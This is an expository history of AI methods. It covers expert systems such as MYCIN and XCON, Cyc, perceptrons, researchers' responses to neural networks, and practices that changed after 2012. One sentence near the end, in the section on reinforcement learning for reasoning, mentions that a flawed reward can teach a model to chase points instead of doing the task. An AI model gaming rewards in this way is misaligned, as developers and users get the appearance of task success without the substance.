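Stockfish's developers could put much of what they knew about chess into one formula, but doctors and engineers rely on many separate pieces of knowledge. In the 1970s, AI researchers began to write these down as if-then rules in programs they called expert systems. An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and rules, and an inference engine that applies the rules to a new case (LIMSWiki, *Expert system*).

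Companies spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s, and the market collapsed after 1987. In speech recognition, translation, vision and chess, specialists' expertise lost value because another method did their task better. Most buyers of expert systems gave up on them before a better one was available.

### A MYCIN rule at work

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed during the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. One of its several hundred rules, slightly simplified, was:

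IF the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet laboratory stain), is round, and grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which a specialist chose on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked backwards, so to identify an organism it first looked for rules that could do so, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor.

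Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain (1.0), fairly sure that the organism is round (0.8) and surer that it grows in chains (0.9). MYCIN uses the lowest of these values, so the rule supports streptococcus with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports it with 0.4, the program combines the two:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

MYCIN treated two rules that supported the same conclusion as independent evidence. If both rules depended on the same doubtful laboratory report, MYCIN in effect counted the report twice. By about 1990, many researchers preferred Bayesian networks, which use ordinary probability and show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. In this one respect, a better method displaced part of the knowledge engineers' craft.

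MYCIN then had to choose drugs, which was a different kind of problem. According to the textbook chapter *Configuration*, the best combination for two possible infections may differ from the best drug for each, because drugs can interfere with one another and doctors want to prescribe as few as possible. Some of this knowledge also went out of date as bacteria became resistant, so laboratories had to keep testing which drugs still worked.

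Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of MYCIN in 1979. They gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to nine people, including five specialists on Stanford's faculty. Eight other specialists then judged the treatments without knowing that one set came from a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty specialist received 50, so the study is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as specialists on meningitis, but not that it was better. Hospitals never used it routinely, partly because a doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions.

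### Interviewing experts and writing rules

The people who built expert systems called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran the program on real cases and showed the specialist the results. The last step was essential because specialists could often recognise a mistake even when they had been unable to state the rule.

*The Formative Years*, John McDermott's 1981 account of the program R1, describes this work in unusual detail. McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, built R1 for Digital Equipment Corporation, which later renamed it XCON. Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of its systems were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went.

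McDermott wrote the first version, with about 250 rules, in three months. It could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the exceptions had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Digital's experts swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the job, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

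Specialists could also disagree, so knowledge engineers commonly relied on one main expert. Sanjay Mittal and Clive Dym argued in 1985 for consulting several, since one person usually didn't know the whole subject. Rules could conflict as well. When two of XCON's rules fitted the same situation and one was more detailed, the program applied that one, on the assumption that it had been written for that special case.

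A single rule could be very specific. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reproduces one with 14 conditions and five actions for putting one type of disk drive in the top of a cabinet.

Many knowledge engineers worked in Lisp, a programming language suited to handling symbols, which let them change a program while it was running. From about 1980, companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold workstations designed for Lisp, at tens of thousands of dollars each. XCON ran on Digital's ordinary computers, but it too used Lisp at first. By August 1980 it needed about 15 minutes of computing for an average order. Digital wanted less than two minutes, so it had the underlying software rewritten in BLISS, a conventional language, and early timings suggested that an average order would then take about a minute and a half.

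### XCON's rules, 1979 to 1989

Digital tested XCON on 50 orders in late 1979. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital began using the program in January 1980.

People at Digital then expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. McDermott says the reports divided fairly evenly among five causes, two of which were typing errors and misunderstandings by the staff. The other three were faults in XCON's data or rules, so those faults affected about 24% of orders.

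About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and McDermott had thought adding the missing parts was one of XCON's main purposes. But the factory staff preferred to assemble what had been ordered while somebody contacted the customer, so they couldn't use diagrams that included the extra parts. The team had to make XCON configure these orders twice.

For its first year of doing its own maintenance, Digital planned a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data, five to maintain the program and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The programmers needed about three months to learn the rule language. Polit, a Digital employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later gave new staff a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the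 largest cost of an expert system.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and was becoming harder to change.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
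| About 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

The last figure comes from Barker and O'Connor's 1989 retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. The textbook chapter cites the same article for about 17,500 rules and more than 31,000 components. The larger number probably includes related programs, such as XSEL, which helped salespeople choose parts.

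Claims about savings also vary. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives about $25 million a year and says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy. The Auckland text reports Digital's own claim of about $40 million a year. Dennis O'Connor had been the project's main sponsor inside Digital since 1979, so he was not a neutral judge of its value. Still, Digital kept paying for the program for years, which suggests the savings were substantial.

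Soloway and colleagues estimated that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is roughly 12 every working day. The textbook chapter gives a figure of about 40%. If the changes were spread randomly across the rules, 13% to 22% of the rules would survive three years unaltered. The true share was probably higher, because Digital must have changed some rules repeatedly and left others alone.

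The knowledge base in Digital's expert system went out of date within a few years, while the method was still in favour, because Digital kept introducing new components and each could make old rules wrong or incomplete. The skill of finding and writing rules stayed useful for much longer, but it also had to change as the program grew. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, that split the work into small, separately named decisions.

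### Why the market collapsed

In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster. By contrast, the consultancy Butler Cox (1987) told its business clients, in a report based on research from the first half of 1987, that they had a "limited window of opportunity" to gain a competitive advantage from expert systems.

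Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt the same year, and Symbolics declined soon afterwards. The main reason was that ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp and were much cheaper. Cagan described Hewlett-Packard's AI Workstation as a software system for this kind of programming. Companies also wanted expert systems that worked with their existing software, and Teknowledge, a leading supplier, rewrote its tools in C, a widely used language. Skill with Lisp machines lost most of its commercial value within a few years, even for people who continued to build expert systems.

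Brittleness explains why customers abandoned expert systems better than cheap workstations do, since the workstations made such systems cheaper to run. An expert system could do well on the cases its rules covered and fail badly just outside them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that practical systems used ready-made tactics and rules from experts because reasoning from basic principles was too slow. When no rule applied, the program had no other way to reason, and MYCIN could not show users the limits of its knowledge.

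The design suited only some problems from the start. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues wrote in *The Organization of Expert Systems* (1982) that the simplest kind of expert system needs reliable data that don't change and few enough possible solutions to search them all. A problem that failed to meet any one of these conditions needed a more complicated design. A buyer who had read about XCON might well have a problem that fitted the method much less well than XCON's did.

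The best evidence on causes is a telephone survey, published in 1995, in which Grandon Gill asked what had happened between 1987 and 1992 to commercial expert systems built in the early and mid-1980s. Only about a third were still in active use and maintained. Most of the others had lapsed because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or nobody had managed the move from development to maintenance. These systems had not failed technically or economically. Losing the developers was so damaging because, as XCON's yearly changes show, a rule base that nobody updated would soon give wrong answers, even if every rule had been right when written.

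Neural networks can't have caused the collapse. Cardon and colleagues found that work on neural networks clearly overtook work on symbols and rules in academic influence only in the mid-1990s. The tasks didn't go away either. Datamation's *Configuring success* put the market for configuration software at about $200 million in the late 1990s and reported forecasts of $600 million for 2000.

Other symbolic methods had meanwhile taken over some of XCON's kind of work. In *Configuration Expert Systems* (1988), Bernd Neumann compared XCON with three similar programs and argued for a design very different from ordinary rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system of this kind that AT&T built to configure telephone equipment from descriptions of the products. PROSE kept the descriptions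 separate from the procedures that used them and checked the descriptions for contradictions. Specifications had usually taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, but PROSE could produce a valid order at the push of a button.

PROSE still needed constant updating. Wright and colleagues found that some AT&T products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, so although a better way of writing down knowledge had made maintenance easier, the knowledge did not last any longer.

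This makes expert systems a poor fit for the measures used in the other cases. Measuring time to dominance requires a date when a rival method first matched the old one, and in the late 1980s most expert systems had no such rival. Companies' willingness to pay people to keep the rules up to date ended first.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. He liked to point out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked.

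One of Lenat's examples was a search for pictures of happy people. Cyc could find a photograph captioned "a man watching his daughter take her first step", although the caption doesn't mention happiness. Its rules stated that parents love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. The team divided the knowledge into contexts, so Cyc could hold that Dracula is a vampire in one context and that no vampires exist in another.

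In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected it eventually to know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu put the eventual total at about 30 million entries, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was nearly six times what Lenat had expected. The number of entries is hard to compare with his estimate because it includes simple facts as well as rules. Cycorp, which took over the project in the 1990s, earned money from contracts with businesses and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading.

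Language models, a general method, eventually took over Cyc's original goal. They learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text and can answer questions about the proud father without anyone writing rules about parents. Cycorp published few results on public benchmarks, so it is impossible to say when language models overtook Cyc. Lenat, who died in 2023, had spent almost forty years on the project. His case shows that a specialist can spend a whole career on one method without it ever doing what he had hoped.

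### Rules, constraints and proofs today

Companies still sell the core of an expert system, which Software Memories' *AI memories* identifies with what the industry now calls a rules engine. Progress' *Corticon Teams with State Departments of Taxation to Save Budget* advertises one that lets US state tax departments change the rules in one place when a new tax law passes. A vendor's page proves only that such products exist, but the use makes sense because tax law already consists of explicit rules, and officials have to be able to show which ones they applied. Someone still has to update the rules after every new law, just as Digital's staff did after every new component.

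Knowledge engineers' work on describing a subject precisely survives in ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. If a medical ontology records that a disease is a type of pneumonia, a search for pneumonia will also find patients with that disease. OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies, is based on description logic, the family of methods AT&T used in PROSE.

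Constraint solvers are programs that search for a combination of choices that meets every stated condition. In one type of AT&T equipment, two kinds of circuit board shared seven slots:

number of interface boards ≤ 7 − number of monitoring boards

A person gives the solver conditions, such as that two monitoring boards leave room for at most five interface boards, and the solver searches for a solution that meets them. The same program can therefore plan a factory's work or configure a telephone exchange. Solvers have improved through better search and faster computers, much as Sutton would predict, but they still depend on people to state the conditions correctly.

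Proof checkers are the most prominent symbolic programs in current AI research. Lean, the one that AI developers use most, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. When Lean rejects a step that a language model proposes, the model can use the response to try again. In 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean had checked. By 2026, developers were also releasing computer-checked proofs of research problems that had been open for decades.

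Dividing the work between the two kinds of program avoids XCON's main difficulty. The language model learns how to find proofs, so nobody has to interview mathematicians and write down their tricks. The checker contains only rules of logic, which don't change when a company launches a new product. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

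## Who resisted neural networks, who switched and who left

Douglas Lenat stayed with hand-written knowledge for almost forty years. In the 1960s, the researchers who built the first neural networks had to decide whether to stay with their method when it seemed to be failing, and most of them moved to other work. Around 2012, specialists in speech, vision and language had to decide whether to take up neural networks.

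### The perceptron and its critics

The perceptron was an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He presented it to the press in July 1958 with his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials.

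Rosenblatt then built the Mark 1, which had 400 light sensors in a square grid. Each of its 512 "association units" received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed wiring. Training changed only the connections from these units to the eight outputs, so the machine had a single trainable layer.

Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt, and Seymour Papert worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. They began studying the perceptron's limits together in about 1963 and published their work in 1969 as the book *Perceptrons*. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research". Olazaran interviewed people on both sides for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Minsky told him that neural network researchers wanted money for bigger machines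 but "didn't seem to be going anywhere".

The book's theorems concern networks with one trainable layer. The simplest case, which another researcher had already discussed in print in 1961, is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit fires if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, where each *x* is 1 for on and 0 for off. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

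- Neither input on, so the unit stays silent: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first on, so it fires: *w*₁ > *t*
- Only the second on, so it fires: *w*₂ > *t*
- Both on, so it stays silent: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* ≥ *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

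Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, and their proofs are still valid. A perceptron can tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every sensor, and each of the Mark 1's units was connected to at most a tenth of them. It can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if it has units whose number of connections grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

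Adding a layer lets a network fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single layer cannot do. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, and a middle unit sends it −2 only when both inputs are on. The output unit therefore receives 1 and fires when one input is on, but receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire when both are on. Researchers knew that extra layers helped, but they had no reliable way to train them. Rosenblatt had proved that his training rule would find suitable weights for a single layer whenever such weights existed, but nobody had a comparable result for several layers.

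Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron to several layers would be sterile, but this was an intuition rather than a theorem, and they said that researchers should try to confirm or reject it. It turned out to be wrong. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, made training several layers practical by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change. It still didn't guarantee finding the best weights.

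### Where the first neural network researchers went

Neural network research was in trouble by about 1965, before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing it, though Minsky had already been making some of the book's arguments in public debates for years. Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train a network's earlier layers.

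Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked on the same problem. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group did have a good rule for a single layer, which changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input on that connection. In the mid-1960s Widrow began using it in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put it into modems and into devices that remove echoes from long-distance calls. Widrow had left neural networks, but this rule, the most useful thing he had learned from them, became standard in telecommunications. By the late 1980s he was again a leading figure in neural networks.

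Charles Rosen's group at SRI, a research institute in California, switched to the winning side, symbolic AI. Money for its neural network machine was running out, and the group couldn't train more than one layer. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members Lisp, and set out to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen says it took 18 months to two years to get the money from the Defense Department's research agency, partly because some people at the agency disliked perceptrons. The group became a leading centre of symbolic AI. Much of what its members knew about training networks was of little use in the new work, but their careers did well.

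Rosenblatt carried on with perceptrons, increasingly isolated, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority, and that this led people to read the proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks altogether. Papert told a similar story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert. Snow White stands for neural networks, and a jealous sister who wants to keep the defence money for herself sends a huntsman, who stands for Minsky and Papert, to kill her.

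This social explanation is only partly convincing. In his thesis, Olazaran assumes from the start that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific dispute ends, so he was bound to find a social cause. In Olazaran's own interviews, Widrow said he gave up mainly because he couldn't train several layers, which suggests a simpler reason for the departures. The social account better explains why so few people returned to the problem in the 1970s, when the only argument against multilayer networks was still an intuition.

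### A poor reputation and a withdrawn paper

The book's reputation lasted much longer than the dispute. According to 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, researchers who presented work on multilayer networks were asked for almost 25 years whether they had read Minsky and Papert. Critics also asked whether they knew about the "peaking phenomenon", in which adding more measurements to a classifier first improves its accuracy and then reduces it if the number of training examples is fixed. A network with thousands of adjustable weights seemed to be an extreme case of this problem. According to the blog, engineers also had good alternatives and were glad to have a reason to avoid a complicated subject.

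Cardon and colleagues write that the symbolic school mocked and ostracised neural network researchers for a long time. Their own citation counts seem to conflict with this, since neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s. But the counts come from searching a general scientific database for terms such as "artificial neural network", which would also find papers by chemists and engineers who used a network as a tool. Neural networks could be popular in those fields and still have a low standing among specialists in vision.

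Yann LeCun had been developing convolutional networks since the 1980s. In early 2012 he complained about their low standing in a letter withdrawing a paper from CVPR, a leading vision conference. The paper was on scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. The system got its features from a convolutional network and could process a small image in less than a second on an ordinary processor. LeCun wrote that it had beaten all published results on three standard datasets and was about ten times as fast as its rivals. The reviewers had given the paper very low scores and, he said, had even counted the absence of hand-designed features against it. He called them clueless or biased and said he would stop submitting to vision conferences until the odds of getting a fair reviewer improved.

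The letter gives only LeCun's side, and conferences reject many good papers. But if he described the reviews correctly, some vision specialists were requiring hand-designed features for their own sake, though the purpose of such features was to improve results. A machine learning conference accepted the paper that year. The Toronto team won the ImageNet contest in October, and in 2015 LeCun gave a keynote talk at CVPR.

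### The case for scepticism

Judging all the sceptics by those reviews would be unfair, because for most of the 1990s and 2000s the established methods did better on the tests that specialists cared about. Even in 2011, a speech network with a single hidden layer made more errors than the Gaussian mixtures it was supposed to replace. A vision researcher who tried a large network on photographs in 2005, with the data and processors of the time, would probably have been disappointed.

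Sceptics also disliked having no guarantee that training would reach the lowest possible error. The error of a support vector machine, a popular alternative, is shaped like a bowl, so a correct program will reach the lowest level from any starting point. The error of a multilayer network has many valleys. Two training runs that start from different weights can end in different places, and when the result is bad, it's hard to know whether to blame the design, the settings or the starting point.

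Some researchers also resisted neural networks because the results were hard to explain. The anonymous vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed says that people in the field believed they should be able to explain every step of their method, and that what they got in 2012 was "a big black box". The objection was practical as well as a matter of professional pride, because an engineer who knows why a feature works has some idea of when it will fail.

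Specialists switched to neural networks because the gap in performance had become too large to ignore. Only the objection about results had been resolved. Developers of large networks still can't prove that training has found the best weights, and nobody can fully explain how the trained networks reach their answers.

The same interviewee remembers Fei-Fei Li asking LeCun at the 2012 workshop whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, and the interview is unreliable on other details, but the basic idea was old. Much of the change was in the amount of data and computation. So sceptics who had tested networks in the 1990s could have been right about their results but wrong to expect them to last.

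Jitendra Malik handled the shift to neural networks better than most. He said in advance what evidence would change his mind, and he changed it when that evidence appeared. The language researcher Bob Moore needed about five years to start taking statistical methods seriously.

### Testing Planck's claim

Malik and Moore are counterexamples to Max Planck's view that new ideas win only when their opponents die, but two cases are weak evidence against it. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the view directly by comparing how quickly older and younger British scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Azoulay and colleagues, this study and later ones gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept new ideas.

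The Darwin case is only a rough guide to AI, because a geologist could accept evolution and keep doing much the same daily work, while a vision specialist who accepted the ImageNet result had to learn new skills. Age might therefore matter more in AI, since someone close to retirement has less time to benefit from retraining.

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens to a research topic when its leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow topics these scientists had worked on with 31,142 similar topics whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison topics, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that ended up among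 the most cited 1%. Many of the new contributors came from other fields and didn't build on the dead scientist's work. The researchers found little sign that eminent scientists had blocked outsiders by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on that scientist's own topic.

This supports part of Planck's claim, but only for ordinary research within a settled paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues point out that researchers stand to lose a great deal by resisting a paradigm shift once it is under way, and they warn against applying their results to fields organised in other ways. AI differs because outsiders don't have to win over a leading figure if they can enter a public contest and get the best score.

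Computer vision changed too quickly for deaths and retirements to be the main cause. Within two years, almost every team in the ImageNet contest was using convolutional networks. If a research career lasts 35 years and ages are evenly spread, about 6% of specialists retire in two years.

That leaves people who switched and people who were new. Newcomers can transform a field without anyone changing their mind. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) reports that the main conferences and journals in language research published about 975 papers in 2015 and more than 8,700 in 2025. If the researchers who wrote those 975 papers had kept publishing at the same rate and in the same style, their work would have made up about 11% of the 2025 total, and the field would have appeared to switch even though they hadn't. Finding out whether they did switch requires tracking individual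 researchers.

### Counting the language researchers who stayed

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traces authors through the ACL archive of language research from 1980 to 2008. From 1989 to 1994, the US government paid for workshops and competitive evaluations that brought many speech researchers to the field. Of the 50 most productive authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition. After the evaluations ended, 16 of those 25 never published at an ACL conference again. The other 9 stayed, mostly by shifting towards language processing.

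The speech researchers' skills were largely still in demand when 64% of them left. They had brought the statistical methods that were then taking over language processing. Anderson and colleagues link the departures to the end of the government programme, and those who left could continue their speech research and publish it at speech conferences. The study's conclusion describes the speech scientists who remained as a large percentage, although they were only 9 of 25.

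For the field as a whole, Anderson and colleagues measured how many authors carried on from one three-year period to the next:

retention = authors active in both periods / authors active in either period

If 100 people publish in one period, 120 in the next and 80 in both, retention is 80 of the 140 people who published in either period, or 57%. Among authors with at least ten papers, retention jumped during the government programme, fell when it ended, and then rose to its highest level after 2002, when statistical methods were standard. So statistical methods did not keep driving out productive authors. This measure misses most people who gave up early, because few of them would have reached ten papers.

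Jurgens did a similar study of the shift to large language models, starting with 5,403 established authors. Each had published at least three papers on language topics between 2015 and 2020, and those papers made up at least half of their output. Of these authors, 4,181, or 77%, published on language again between 2021 and 2026. One paper in those six years was enough to count as active, so the figure includes anyone who published in 2021 and quit when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It therefore doesn't show how many people quit out of the despair that some felt at the time.

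Those who stayed active sent more of their work to general machine learning conferences and journals. The table gives the average change in each author's share of papers between the two periods, in percentage points:

| Length of career in 2020 | Machine learning venues | Language venues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | +7.4 | −11.5 |
| 4 to 8 years | +8.7 | −8.7 |
| 9 to 15 years | +10.5 | −8.6 |
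| More than 15 years | +7.3 | −8.9 |

None of the differences between age groups is statistically reliable once Jurgens corrects for the number of comparisons. In the part of AI where the latest change was most disruptive, veterans moved about as much as beginners, which is evidence against Planck's claim. But the comparison leaves out the 1,222 people who stopped publishing on language, so it would miss the effect if older researchers were more likely to stop.

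Fame made more difference than age to how far authors moved away from language venues. The most cited quarter reduced their share at those venues by about 8 points less than the least cited quarter, but both groups increased their share at machine learning venues equally.

It's also unclear how much a change of venue reflects a change of skills. With broad subject categories, Jurgens attributes 58% of the gain at machine learning venues to authors sending the same kind of work to a different place. With 50 finer topics, the figure is about half, and the rest reflects a move to topics that machine learning venues already favoured. A parsing expert could also have moved for the citations without learning anything new, since papers at machine learning venues received 75% more citations than closely matched papers at language venues, and 118% more when comparing papers by the same person.

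Publication records also cannot show what became of the 1,222. Some may have found that their skills were no longer wanted, while others may have joined companies that publish little, where the same skills could be worth more than before. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer of IBM, for example, stopped publishing in the language journals in the 1990s because a finance firm had hired them, while the methods they had helped to invent were taking over the field.

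## What deep learning practitioners have had to relearn since 2012

People who switched to deep learning soon had to relearn parts of it. They still train many-layered networks with backpropagation, as they did in 2012, but many of the techniques for making this work went out of use within a few years.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining, dropout and recurrent networks

Around 2006, deep networks that started from random weights usually trained badly, so Hinton's group pretrained them one layer at a time. By 2012, speech engineers had found that carefully chosen starting weights saved about as much time as pretraining, and AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest without pretraining.

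AlexNet relied on dropout, then a recent technique. For each training image, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers, so no unit could depend on particular others. This helped stop a network with 60 million weights from memorising 1.2 million images. Within about five years, vision researchers no longer considered dropout crucial. They had other tools, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Developers of large language models often omit dropout, because a model that sees most of its text only once has less opportunity to memorise it.

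Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward, took more skill to train. If each step passes back 90% of the error signal, only about 0.003% is left after 100 steps, so the network can't learn from distant words. Practitioners reduced the problem with long short-term memory (LSTM), a design whose adjustable gates control how much old information the network keeps. They also learned how many layers to stack and how to prevent sudden large changes in the weights. From 2017, the transformer made most of this knowledge unnecessary because attention connects distant words directly.

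According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing LSTMs with transformers made a huge difference, which grows with the size of the training run. Someone who compared the two on a small computer in 2017 would have seen only part of that difference. This may help explain why some experienced researchers dismissed the transformer.

### From fine-tuning to prompting

After BERT, language specialists usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model for each task. They had to collect labelled examples and learn how long they could train the model before it began to lose abilities it had gained in pretraining. Once people could describe a task in words to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, far fewer tasks required a separate model.

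Describing the task then became a skill. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's accuracy on one set rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The sentence made the model write out its working, which it could then use to produce the answer.

This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, soon became less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested it on abstract puzzles. It improved GPT-3.5's results on two datasets, but the stronger GPT-4 did no better or slightly worse. On a third dataset, it made every model worse. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes adding the same sentence to questions for GPT-4, which sometimes gave no reasons or gave them only after its answer. A firmer instruction made GPT-4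 reason first, but its answers then agreed less with people's than they had without any such prompt (the correlation was 0.15 lower).

Neither study tested arithmetic, where the sentence had helped most. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, so users no longer had to ask it to. The sentence was valuable for about two years. Explaining clearly what result one wants is a different skill, and nothing in these studies suggests it has lost value.

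### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train models like o1 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Developers who had focused on improving text prediction now needed to know how to choose problems and design rewards.

Pretraining loss does not capture the resulting gains. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports these figures from Jared Kaplan's December 2026 post. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

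| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher despite a clearly lower loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that the loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

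Developers of reasoning models kept the transformer, backpropagation and pretraining, so the models' arrival was not a paradigm shift if that means a change in the basic method, although Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call it one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. But they found that extending the trend in capabilities from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They estimate that progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024. That date is uncertain, because it falls some months before o1's release and their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

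The new skills may have spread slowly between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's pace of progress about doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, though other explanations are possible, such as AI's growing help with research.

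Pretraining skill looked less valuable in early 2025 than it turned out to be. In a January 2025 draft of *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Anthropic's loss was consistent with this, staying at 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025. But it had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in an internal model that November. A pretraining specialist who changed field in early 2025 would have missed the later improvement.

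According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's reward can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. Practitioners are also still learning how to make models benefit from more computation per task than they ever used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, considers this a more recent development than long reasoning.

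### Scaffolding around agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. The scaffolding that engineers build around it, now usually called a harness, includes the standing instructions, the tools, and the rules for shortening a conversation that has grown too long. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) traces the idea to ReAct, a prompting method from October 2022 in which the model reasons, acts, looks at the result, and repeats.

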